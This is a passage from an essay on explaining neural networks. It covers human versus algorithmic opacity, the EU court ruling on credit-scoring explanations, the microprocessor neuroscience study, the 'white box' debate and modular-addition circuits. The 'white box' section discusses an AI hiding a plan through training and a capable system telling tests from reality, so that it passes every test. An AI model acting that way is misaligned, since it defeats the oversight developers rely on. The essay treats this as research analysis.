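Nobody can say in ordinary words what this quantity stands for, so nobody can say what the network "believes" when the quantity is large. Turning the second pixel blue might change the network's answer for one picture but make no difference for the next. Dennett allows us to attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps us predict its behavior reliably, and a "belief" about the second pixel would not. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a proper black box. A separate tool could approximate the quantity in plain words, but nobody could check the approximation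 because nobody knows what the quantity means. They conclude that only design explanations are left.

The argument moves too quickly from the parts of the network to the whole. Dennett's test concerns behavior, and a network full of uninterpretable quantities might still be easy to predict, just as Mary's friends can predict what she will do without interpreting her neurons. Zerilli gives an example from 2016, when Marco Ribeiro and colleagues examined a network that distinguished wolves from huskies. Their tool, LIME, explains an individual answer by repeatedly altering the input, recording how the output changes, and fitting a simple model to the results. They found that the network relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. "It takes snow as a sign of a wolf" is a short explanation in terms of a belief, yet it predicts the network's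 mistakes and is enough to show that the classification was unjustified.

The conclusion about design explanations also has the access fault. If nobody knows what the quantity stands for, anyone with the file can read a design explanation that cites it, but the explanation won't help them understand the decision. Zerilli borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for this situation, in which every step of a computation is visible but the steps don't explain how the system decides. A proper black box would have no useful explanation at either level. That would be a reason not to use it for important decisions, as the House of Lords committee wanted, but not a reason to prefer design explanations.

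### When a short explanation is too short

Zerilli defends treating people and networks alike by using a distinction that Marr drew in 1977. Some abilities can be explained by an orderly analysis of the task. Others depend on many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Zerilli puts both deep networks and human practical reasoning in the second group. He argues that if a machine takes over a person's job and is no less transparent than the person was, the same norms should apply to it unless there is a special reason against them.

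An explanation that meets those norms has to be brief and predict the system's decisions considerably better than chance. If a city council banned tall buildings, the public would learn more from the two or three considerations that swayed the majority than from scans of the members' brains. Zerilli thinks brief explanations of software can predict well too, and cites Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's 2018 study of an American tool that scores offenders' risk of reoffending. But the study found only that age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool did with 137 variables. Two methods can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individual offenders, so the result doesn't show that those two facts predict the tool's scores.

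Zerilli calls for a deeper explanation when a short one doesn't predict reliably, when a system has malfunctioned, as in the Boeing crash, and more generally when someone is trying to control or improve a system. Very simple systems should also come with a full account of their workings, partly because what they do hardly amounts to deciding.

People may also know a system's reason without knowing whether to act on it. Suppose a system finds that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. This is probably because hospitals treat these patients more aggressively. A doctor who knows only that the system counts asthma in a patient's favor can't tell whether to follow its advice. The doctor needs to know how hospitals treat these patients, and reading the system's weights wouldn't reveal that. In this case, the deeper explanation isn't a lower-level description of the system.

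Zerilli is less demanding about whether an explanation is faithful to the system. A parole model might use age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data, while an explanation tool reports race as the reason for a high score. Zerilli calls such an explanation misleading to some extent, but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. A prisoner who wants to challenge the score would also need to know whether the model uses race itself or something that correlates with it, because the prisoner would have to prove different things in each case.

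It is also unclear how accurate the predictions must be. Zerilli requires them to be at least as accurate as predictions based on human reasons, but admits that it may be impossible to measure how accurate those are. He sees no basis for thinking that a classifier's "reasons" are less faithful than a person's, partly because classifiers are too simple to deceive anyone. Developers now test AI agents for deception, so this assumption doesn't extend to them.

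### The same reason from a person and from a machine

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that opaque AI may be as transparent as people are, but rejects the conclusion that we should demand no more of AI than of people. Hill's reason is that the hidden processes differ. Those behind human decisions evolved slowly in similar environments and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect from them. Those in AI systems vary with their data, goals and programming, and they change quickly.

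Hill's most extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned that an AI system might follow its instructions in a strange way and turn the universe into paper clips. We may not know how people make decisions, but we know that nobody will decide to do that. Hill's more ordinary example is that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an AI system trained on their decisions might develop new forms of racism that are harder to detect.

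This moves the dispute from levels to background knowledge. Suppose a person and a network both classify an animal as a wolf, and the explanation given in each case is that it looks like earlier examples of wolves. The two explanations have the same level and grain. But listeners fill in the person's explanation from their experience of people, and assume that the person was looking at the animal. The same assumption would be wrong for Ribeiro's network, which relied on the snow. Any explanation by reasons is incomplete, and it is useful only to people who can guess what it leaves out. An argument can therefore pass the matching test and still fail, because a listener may learn much more from one of two matched explanations than from the other.

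Hill probably overstates how safe human opacity is, since hidden prejudice in judges and employers has done great harm. The difference between human and AI opacity could also shrink, and Hill accepts that it might vanish if there were a single kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and that people had observed for a long time. In one respect a network is easier to get to know than a judge, because researchers can run it on a million invented cases. Hill concludes that AI needs to be more transparent, but the argument supports demanding more evidence about AI systems, some of which testing can provide as well as explanation can.

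Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that giving a reason for a decision creates a kind of commitment. If a recruiter rejects an applicant for lack of experience and then hires somebody equally inexperienced, colleagues will complain of inconsistency. People therefore tend to bring their later decisions into line with the reasons they have given, so a reason that was inaccurate at first can become accurate.

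Peters finds some support for this in experiments where participants unwittingly defended a choice they had not made. When researchers later offered them the same options, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a study of opinions about policy, the change was still there a week later, especially among participants who had given reasons. A tool like LIME has no comparable effect on the network it describes. If it reports that a model scores prisoners by age when the model uses ethnicity, the report stays wrong until a programmer corrects it.

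Peters adds that human experts often acquire their intuitions by practicing explicit rules that other people have examined and criticized, until the rules become habits. A doctor who can no longer say why a diagnosis seems right may still be relying on good reasons learned years ago. Networks, by contrast, extract their patterns from data largely on their own. Peters acknowledges that people absorb prejudices the same way they absorb good rules.

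Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones, and knows of no study that compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions. The benefit also comes too late for the person who received the first, inaccurate reason. The contrast applies to explanations from a separate tool. But a language model that reasons in writing before it answers uses its own text as input for what it writes next, so its stated reasons can influence its answer even if they don't describe how it reached that answer.

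### How well people understand judges

Hill and Peters both assume that people know roughly how other people make decisions. Experiments in *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi et al., 2022) suggest that people know less about this than they think.

The researchers first tested whether the double standard exists. In three experiments with about 200 online participants each, some participants read about a human expert and others about an algorithm doing the same job. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the expert or algorithm should have to explain the decision. For predicting whether an offender would reoffend, the average was 5.17 for a judge and 5.79 for an algorithm. For assessing video interviews it was 4.73 for a recruiter and 5.66 for an algorithm, and for reading medical scans it was 5.43 for a radiologist and 5.77 for an algorithm. The double standard is real but modest, and participants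 wanted a good deal of explanation from people too.

The researchers asked participants to rate how well they understood a decision process, then to explain it in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something. Participants then rated their understanding again. A large drop suggests that they had overestimated it at first. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) reports that participants in the first of these studies claimed to understand the human expert better than the algorithm in all three settings. Trying to explain the process lowered both ratings, especially the one for the human.

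Bonezzi and colleagues tested why in two further experiments with 400 participants each. They suspected that people imagine how they would do the job themselves and assume that the expert does it the same way. In the experiment about judges, they told some participants that ordinary people are good at predicting who will reoffend, and others that ordinary people are very bad at it. In the experiment about radiologists, they asked half the participants to write about how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm.

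| Decider and condition | Understanding before explaining (1–7) | After explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, task described as easy | 4.64 | 3.26 |
| Algorithm, task described as easy | 3.96 | 3.23 |
| Judge, task described as very difficult | 3.76 | 3.29 |
| Algorithm, task described as very difficult | 3.99 | 3.08 |
| Radiologist | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Algorithm | 3.23 | 2.72 |
| Radiologist, after writing about differences | 3.25 | 2.89 |
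| Algorithm, after writing about differences | 3.51 | 2.86 |

People claimed to understand the human better than the algorithm only when they could easily imagine themselves in the human's place. After trying to explain the process, participants rated their understanding of both the human and the algorithm at about 3, and the ratings did not differ significantly within either experiment. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about medical decisions in experiments with 2,699 participants.

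The illusion also seems to affect trust. In a final experiment, Bonezzi and colleagues asked 300 people to imagine that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them after a video interview. Trust in the decision averaged 4.05 for the recruiter and 2.88 for the algorithm. Differences in claimed understanding statistically accounted for a little over a third of that gap, so most of it must have other sources.

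These results undermine one common reason for the double standard, but they don't show that judges and algorithms are equally opaque. The participants were members of the public, and the ratings measure their confidence, not their knowledge. The question was also about the process, the level at which Zerilli and colleagues expected human decisions to be opaque. Someone who doesn't know how radiologists read a scan may still know that they don't base their reading on the label's typeface. Hill's argument depends on this kind of knowledge, but nobody tested whether participants could predict an expert's decisions or rule out absurd ones.

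Explanations of algorithms can also create illusions. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people feel they understand an algorithm better when they believe an explanation is available, even if they never read it. This feeling can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A legal right to an explanation might have the same effect, so it matters what the law requires the explanation to contain.

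### A court chooses a level

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. It also entitles the people affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase doesn't specify a level of description, since "logic" could mean a formula, a procedure or a set of reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what the phrase requires.

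The case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that CK was not creditworthy enough. When CK asked how, the company replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent CK a score that indicated very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive much more information to check the company's account, including the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after.

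The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step, because CK could not be expected to follow either. But the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. For a credit profile, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the actual assessment differed from the score CK received, the company would have to explain the difference.

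In Marr's terms, the judges chose the algorithmic level at a coarse grain. They reasoned from the purpose of the explanation. The GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The judges agreed with Zerilli and colleagues that a person needs a short, intelligible explanation rather than the system's internal details. But "actually applied" seems to require more faithfulness than Zerilli's later account does. An explanation that predicted parole scores by citing race, when the model used age and criminal history, would not describe the procedure actually applied.

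Telling people what would have changed the result may not be enough to meet that demand. Even if a blue second pixel would have changed the answer in the dog example, knowing this would not explain how the network recognizes dogs. CK also could not check whether the company's explanation was true. The Court partly addressed this problem by ruling that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The customer may therefore get a summary while a judge examines the formula, much as Zednik's loan officer and engineer need different information about the same system.

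Regulators have since been working out which decisions the rules cover and how to enforce them. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of national regulators, accepts that the rules may sometimes cover a platform's automated choice of what to show a user. The Dutch regulator has fined Uber almost €825 million for making automated decisions unlawfully and telling people too little about profiling, the board reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The board has chosen automated hiring decisions for its 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. The Court considered the right of access again in March 2026, in a case that Mondaq says concerned abusive requests for data.

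The expert's list in CK's case gives a formula and a fixed value for each factor, which suggests a fairly simple scoring system. The ruling therefore leaves open what a company must do if it uses a deep network and nobody can state the principles the network applies. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post about recent research, reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that the most popular explanation methods cannot tell people whether a decision about them was wrong. If complexity is no excuse and the available tools can't explain a decision faithfully, a strict reading of the ruling would bar such networks from these decisions.

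## A microprocessor and a set of open weights: access to every part without understanding

A customer like CK cannot see inside the system that scored them. Scientists and developers, by contrast, can often inspect every part of a system without knowing how it works. Many neuroscientists have believed that bigger recordings would show them how the brain works. Jonas, in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, explains that this was hard to check because researchers needed the data to test their methods of analysis, but needed tested methods to tell whether the data would help. So Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a computer chip, where they could compare the results with a textbook account of how the chip works.

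### A games console as a laboratory animal

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had stripped the casing from several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. Jonas and Kording ran a simulation based on this wiring diagram. It gave them the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated the chip as an animal, each transistor as a neuron, and three games, Space Invaders, Donkey Kong and Pitfall, as the animal's behaviors. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the chip only started each one and ran it for ten seconds.

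A student of computer architecture learns to describe such a chip as repeating a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, which adds the contents of two one-byte stores called registers. The student can also explain how the arithmetic unit adds. Its adder for whole bytes is built from adders for single binary digits, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

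Most of this account does not refer to individual transistors. The account also leaves out Donkey Kong, because all three games are lists of instructions in memory that run on the same circuits.

### Why the results misled

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do after losing it. Jonas and Kording damaged each of the microprocessor's transistors in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

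| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but the slip makes no difference to the result.

Jonas and Kording call their finding that 186 transistors each stopped a single game "grossly misleading". It might suggest, they write, that there is a Donkey Kong transistor, but each transistor does a small job, such as a step in adding two digits, that any program might need. One game probably fails alone because its opening instructions use a circuit that the other two games don't need before their first picture. If so, the list of 186 depends on which games the experimenters chose, and Jonas and Kording doubt that it would hold for others.

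The 1,565 harmless cases are just as hard to interpret. Damaging a transistor that matters only later in the game would look harmless, and so would damaging one that had to be on anyway. In the first version of the paper, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that one might think some transistors "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published version uses "uniquely necessary", which is more accurate. Damaging a part can show that a system needs it under the test conditions, but not what the part contributes.

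Another common method is the tuning curve, a graph of how often a neuron fires against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a transistor "firing", and plotted the rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as some neurons do. But none of the five they illustrate has a direct role in setting pixel brightness. They think the curves probably reflect different stages of the game. A new stage changes both what the chip is doing and what is on the screen, so the two are correlated although neither controls the other.

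They also recorded which of 64 transistors switched on at the same moment. Most pairs showed almost no correlation, as if the transistors were independent. Yet the number that switched on together varied in a way that independent transistors could not produce. A little algebra shows how both can be true. If each of *n* transistors has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

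nσ² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 64 transistors and an invented correlation of only 0.02, the term in brackets is 2.26. A correlation too weak to notice in any one pair more than doubles the variance of the total, because there are 2,016 pairs. Neuroscientists have also found weak pairwise correlations alongside large variation in the total in brains, and often hope this pattern will reveal how neurons interact. The chip produces the same pattern even though its parts interact very simply, so the pattern is compatible with very different mechanisms.

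Some of the other methods produced true results. One of them, Granger causality, counts region X as influencing region Y if X's past activity improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Jonas and Kording could separate the true findings from the false ones only because they already knew how the processor worked.

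When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, two of the patterns matched the chip's clock and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real variables in the processor, and finding them in raw data is an achievement. But they identified the patterns by comparison with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Without that list, a scientist would have had six unlabeled curves. Even with the label, knowing that a chip has a clock tells a scientist when its steps happen but doesn't explain what they compute.

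### How far the result extends

The experiment tested the methods of neuroscience, mostly classic ones that graduate students learn, rather than what a determined investigator could find out. Jonas and Kording applied these methods in a deliberately naive way. They suggest several improvements, such as having the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, which would make damaging its transistors more informative, or using the knowledge that processors contain adders to search for one. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but would not with their current approaches.

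A chip also differs from a brain. Neurons are slower than transistors, have far more inputs and work in parallel, and brains evolved rather than being designed. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences call for caution, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. That seems fair for the correlations and rhythms, which looked much alike in both. It is less clear for damage studies, because surgery and strokes damage whole regions, and a brain region may have a more specific function than a transistor. Even so, Jonas and Kording deny that knowing which region a function depends on amounts to understanding that function.

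The chip is in one way the most favorable case, because engineers wrote a tidy account of it first and then built the chip to match. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy like the chip's could summarize the brain. The same doubt applies to a trained network, so if a method fails to find clean modules in one, the method might be at fault or the network might not have any.

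Access is still useful. Jonas and Kording could not have simulated the chip without its full wiring diagram. But the chip shows the access fault more clearly than most cases, because they had complete access and a textbook already contained the understanding that the methods failed to produce.

### "White box" and "inscrutable"

Developers have the same kind of access to neural networks. In September 2023 Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI, based an argument for optimism on this access in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Belrose called networks "white boxes" because developers have "full read-write access to their internals" and can analyze and manipulate them "at essentially no cost". Human brains, Belrose wrote, are black boxes. Nobody has a map of the connections among a person's 86 billion neurons, scanners pick up only coarse traces of their activity, and electrodes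 reach a tiny fraction of them. Parents therefore have to shape children from outside, through example, reward and punishment.

The most important use of this access is gradient descent, the standard method of training. Developers choose a measure of error, *L*. For each weight *w*, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

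w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size, and training repeats the step many times. Nobody can do this to a brain. Belrose considered the method almost impossible to trick, and argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would "notice this" and make the plan less likely, because it favors simple solutions and a secret plot would not help the model earn good feedback. Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the argument later that year in an essay, *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

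Other writers on AI risk call the same weights inscrutable. Steven Byrnes, replying to the joint essay in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), thought both sides should be able to agree on two facts. Developers can view every weight and activation in a language model and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even with a mouse. But if the model reliably answers "apple", a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, if an airplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably find out why fairly quickly.

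The figure of decades was a guess, and researchers have since traced part of how language models produce particular answers, but the contrast with the airplane doesn't depend on that figure. Byrnes thought that neither fact alone justified optimism or pessimism about AI, and asked everyone to stop using the terms "black box" and "white box".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, also replied. Soares saw a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. Having them was a reason for hope, Soares thought, but the slow pace of interpretability research undermined it. Soares also worried that researchers who began to understand networks would notice wasteful parts of the design and use that knowledge to build more capable systems before they knew enough to make those systems safe.

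Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood the white-box argument. Pope's point was that optimization with access to a system's internals controls the system better than optimization without it, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works. He said this had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability. Belrose had said much the same in the discussion of the September essay, calling interpretability "icing on the cake" and cheap gradient-based training sufficient for good-enough alignment.

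In that discussion, a critic distinguished being able to adjust a system from being able to explain it. A black box with knobs on the outside is still a black box, however much the knobs change what it does. By contrast, anyone can learn in half a minute how an old thermostat works, because a strip of two metals bends as it warms and trips a switch. If the dial is broken, nobody can adjust it, but it is no harder to understand. The two properties give four combinations:

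| | Easy to adjust | Hard to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to explain | A short program with its source code | A thermostat with a broken dial |
| Hard to explain | A trained network | A brain, described by its neurons |

Pope and Belrose call a network a white box because every part of it can be accessed (the left-hand column), and their critics call it inscrutable because it is not understood (the bottom row). Both descriptions are correct. Part of the dispute therefore comes from using "white box" to mean both access and understanding, and Byrnes was right that dropping the phrase would help.

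But the critics' reading had some basis in Belrose's essay, which claimed that developers can both analyze and manipulate a network with almost no effort or expense. That is roughly true of manipulation, but researchers often need months to analyze a small part of one model. The claim about analysis is an example of the access fault, and the later defense keeps only the claim about manipulation.

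### Whether adjusting a network is enough

A real disagreement remains about whether developers can make an AI system safe by adjusting it without being able to explain it. This matters most for the claim about the secret murder plot. People attribute a plot to a system when they take the intentional stance, whereas gradient descent works on weights, and the two are connected only through the measure of error. Suppose a model has a plan that doesn't affect anything it does during training. A small change to the weights behind that plan would then leave the error unchanged, so ∂L/∂w would be zero for those weights and the update would not alter them. "Notice" is a misleading word for what gradient descent does, since it responds only to what changes the error.

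Belrose and Pope, whom Byrnes quotes, answered that training could dismantle the circuitry that holds the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance. A useless plan takes up room, so there may be some pressure against it even if it never shows in the model's behavior. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from read-write access. It depends on whether the network is short of room, whether small steps lead from the old circuit to a better one, and whether the plan is really useless. If a model behaved well in training because it was hiding its aims, those aims would be part of why it scored well.

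Byrnes objected that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite it. The example is weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because Byrnes suspects that the brain edits desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent. Byrnes offered it as a warning about future AI that learns as brains do, and found both the optimistic and the pessimistic stories plausible for systems trained like the language models of 2023.

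*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, another reply to the joint essay, is more skeptical. It argues that being able to read and write the weights does not give developers control over what an AI thinks about. If a system is capable enough and wants something different from what its developers want, they may also be unable to convince it that a simulated test is real. Developers who don't understand how the system reasons could then see it pass every test and still not know what it would do outside them.

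Belrose and Pope are right that training gives developers a far more precise tool than parents have. But the tool works on what developers can measure, and confidence about situations the measurements don't cover would require a further argument or some knowledge of what the network has learned.

### The explanation that always exists

It is easy to deny that any network is inexplicable, because someone could make a complete and correct record of every multiplication and addition that led to any of its answers. A language model with ten billion weights, all of them in use, carries out roughly twenty billion such operations for each piece of text it processes. Someone who read one operation a second would need more than 600 years to read the record for one piece, and would still be unable to say why the model chose "apple" over "banana".

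Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide the tools to say what is wrong with such an explanation. They call interpretability a "strange science". Physicists look for mathematics to describe what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers already know the mathematics exactly and have to run experiments to find out what it does. These researchers know essentially everything about Marr's implementation level but lack explanations at the levels above.

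Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that understanding something is closely related to being able to compress it. A formula and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions, and can also predict positions that nobody has recorded. People must also be able to use the compressed version to grasp what is going on, since a zip file is shorter than the document it contains but no easier to understand.

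They also distinguish behaviorally faithful explanations, which give the same outputs as the network, from explanatorily faithful ones, whose steps match too. If an explanation assigns values *sᵢ* to each layer *i*, and the network's activations at that layer are *xᵢ*, then the explanation is explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that *sᵢ* is close to *xᵢ* at each layer.

By this measure, no explanation can do better than the trace on the input it records, because the trace copies the activations, so *sᵢ* = *xᵢ* throughout. But it compresses nothing and covers no other input. Providing all the weights would cover every input, but it would only offer the network as an explanation of itself. The trace contains no errors but is still a poor explanation, and adding detail would not improve it.

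A better explanation has to leave things out, and which details it can safely omit depends on the question. Zednik's regulator could ignore most of the loan system's arithmetic, but the engineer who has to correct the system could ignore much less of it.

The trace also doesn't guarantee that a better explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalize, meaning networks that handle new cases by using regularities in their training data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the principle is false.

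Researchers have recovered compact algorithms from some small networks, which supports the principle for those cases. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may also have memorized some of its answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. A memorized answer has a complete trace, but no general rule behind it that we could state as an explanation. So the claim that every network has an explanation is trivially true if a trace counts as one, but still open if people must be able to use the explanation.

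### Understanding the recipe instead

Jonas and Kording remarked that if the brain learns by anything like gradient descent, it may be hard to understand for the same reasons as deep networks. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Kording pointed out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognize objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. They proposed understanding such a network through its architecture, the objective it learns to meet, and its learning rule, all of which are simple to state. Brains might likewise be easier to understand through the rules of learning and development than through the finished connections.

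A recipe like this can explain why one design learns faster than another, or why a network fails to learn at all. McCoy and colleagues needed only one part of the recipe, the objective of predicting text, to make their prediction about GPT-4's counting.

But the recipe is short partly because it leaves out the training data. Ribeiro's network learned to rely on snow from its training pictures. If those pictures had shown wolves in summer, the same architecture, objective and learning rule would have produced a network that relied on something else, and nobody could tell the two networks apart by reading the hundred lines of code.

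Adding the data to the training recipe helps, but the recipe is then no longer short, and it may still not be enough because training usually starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data can end with different circuits. The recipe describes many possible networks, while a bank, hospital or regulator usually needs to know about the one in use.

The phrase "algorithmic level" makes this gap easy to overlook, because researchers use it for two different procedures. Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed, in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), apply Marr's scheme to methods of machine learning, and for them the algorithm is the procedure for training. Adam Davies and Ashkan Khakzar, in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), mean the procedure that the trained network carries out when it handles an input. In symbols, training is a procedure *A* that turns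 data *D* and starting weights *w₀* into final weights *w*, and the trained network is a function *f* that uses those weights to turn an input *x* into an output *y*:

A(D, w₀) = w  and  f(x; w) = y

Marr's scheme fits both, since each is a process that turns one thing into another by a series of steps. But Marr asked how the cash register adds, not how the factory assembled it, so his question corresponds to asking about *f*. Developers who say they know the algorithm behind their model are usually right about *A*, since they wrote it, but they may have no idea what steps *f* carries out beyond the arithmetic.

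Someone who knows only how a network was trained doesn't know what it learned, and so can't rule out that it relies on snow. Researchers who have worked out the procedure the trained network uses can rule that out, at least for the kinds of input they examined, but they may not know why training produced that procedure or whether another run would produce it again. This is a practical problem for companies that replace their models every few months, because an explanation of the old model may be wrong for the new one even if the training code hasn't changed.

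## Adding numbers on a clock face: one algorithm or several?

The universality hypothesis is that networks that learn related tasks converge on similar solutions, whatever their architecture or starting weights. If so, an explanation of one network should often apply to another. A long dispute about the hypothesis concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face.

Adding two numbers modulo n means dividing their sum by n and keeping the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, 5 + 9 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2. A network that learns this task receives the two numbers as arbitrary labels, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5. It scores every possible answer from 0 to n − 1, and its answer is the one with the highest score.

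Researchers can study small networks of this kind almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used n = 113, which gave 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough to try every one. Their main network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in language models, with 512 neurons in its middle layer. Mathematicians also understand the task thoroughly, so only the network's procedure was unknown.

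The network trained on 30 per cent of the questions and soon memorized their answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the other questions correctly, which memorization could not explain. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely shown how to track a mechanism while it forms.

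### The clock procedure

Nanda and colleagues worked out the following steps:

1. Place each number on a circle, with a at the angle 2πfa/n. The whole number f is the frequency. With f = 1 the circle is an ordinary clock face, and with f = 5 successive numbers are five hours apart.
2. Add the two angles. The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it combines them by the rules cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
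3. Score each possible answer c by cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. Do the same for several frequencies and add up the scores.

For 5 + 9 modulo 12 with f = 1, the angles are 150° and 270°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. Answer 2 therefore scores 1, and answer 3, which is 30° away, scores 0.87.

A lead of 0.13 is small, and with n = 113 the nearest wrong answer would score more than 0.998. Adding scores from other frequencies widens the lead. On the circle with f = 5, answer 3 is 150° away from answer 2 and scores −0.87, so across the two circles answer 2 totals 2 and answer 3 totals 0. The best wrong answers are now 0 and 4, which total 1 each.

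The main network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed them, but performance improved slightly when they removed all the others. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

### The pizza procedure

Step 2 of the clock needs multiplication, which ordinary layers of a network do poorly. A transformer can multiply with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input counts. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks for n = 59 but fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally. These networks still learned the task by averaging the two points instead of adding their angles.

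The midpoint between two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them. For 5 and 9 that is 210°, half of 420°, so doubling the direction again gives two o'clock. The network can do the doubling with absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. But the midpoint lies inside the circle, and its distance from the center depends on how far apart a and b are. The score becomes

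|cos(πf(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

For 5 + 9 modulo 12, the first factor is cos 60° = 0.5, so the pizza algorithm gives answer 2 a score of 0.5 and answer 3 a score of 0.43, half of what the clock algorithm gives them. The order stays the same, but the gap between them is also halved.

If a and b differ by 6, they are opposite each other on the clock face and their midpoint is the center. So 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint, although their answers differ. At the center, every answer scores zero, so the network has no signal.

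Using several frequencies fixes this when n is odd, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are close together on another. With n = 13 and a difference of 6, the first factor is 0.12 for f = 1 but 0.97 for f = 2. In the n = 59 network, Zhong and colleagues measured 32.8 per cent accuracy when they kept one circle and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

More frequencies would not be enough on a twelve-hour clock. For numbers that differ by 6, every odd frequency gives zero, and every even frequency puts c and c + 6 at the same point, so the right answer ties with a wrong one. A different repair works there too. The trained networks also contained circles with doubled frequencies, which contribute a term proportional to

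−cos(2πf(a − b)/n) · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

This term is largest for pairs of numbers where the pizza algorithm contributes nothing. For other pairs it can lower the right answer's score, so it needs a smaller weight than the pizza term. At half the pizza's weight, for example, the two terms together multiply the clock's score by between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, which is close to the clock algorithm with its scores scaled down.

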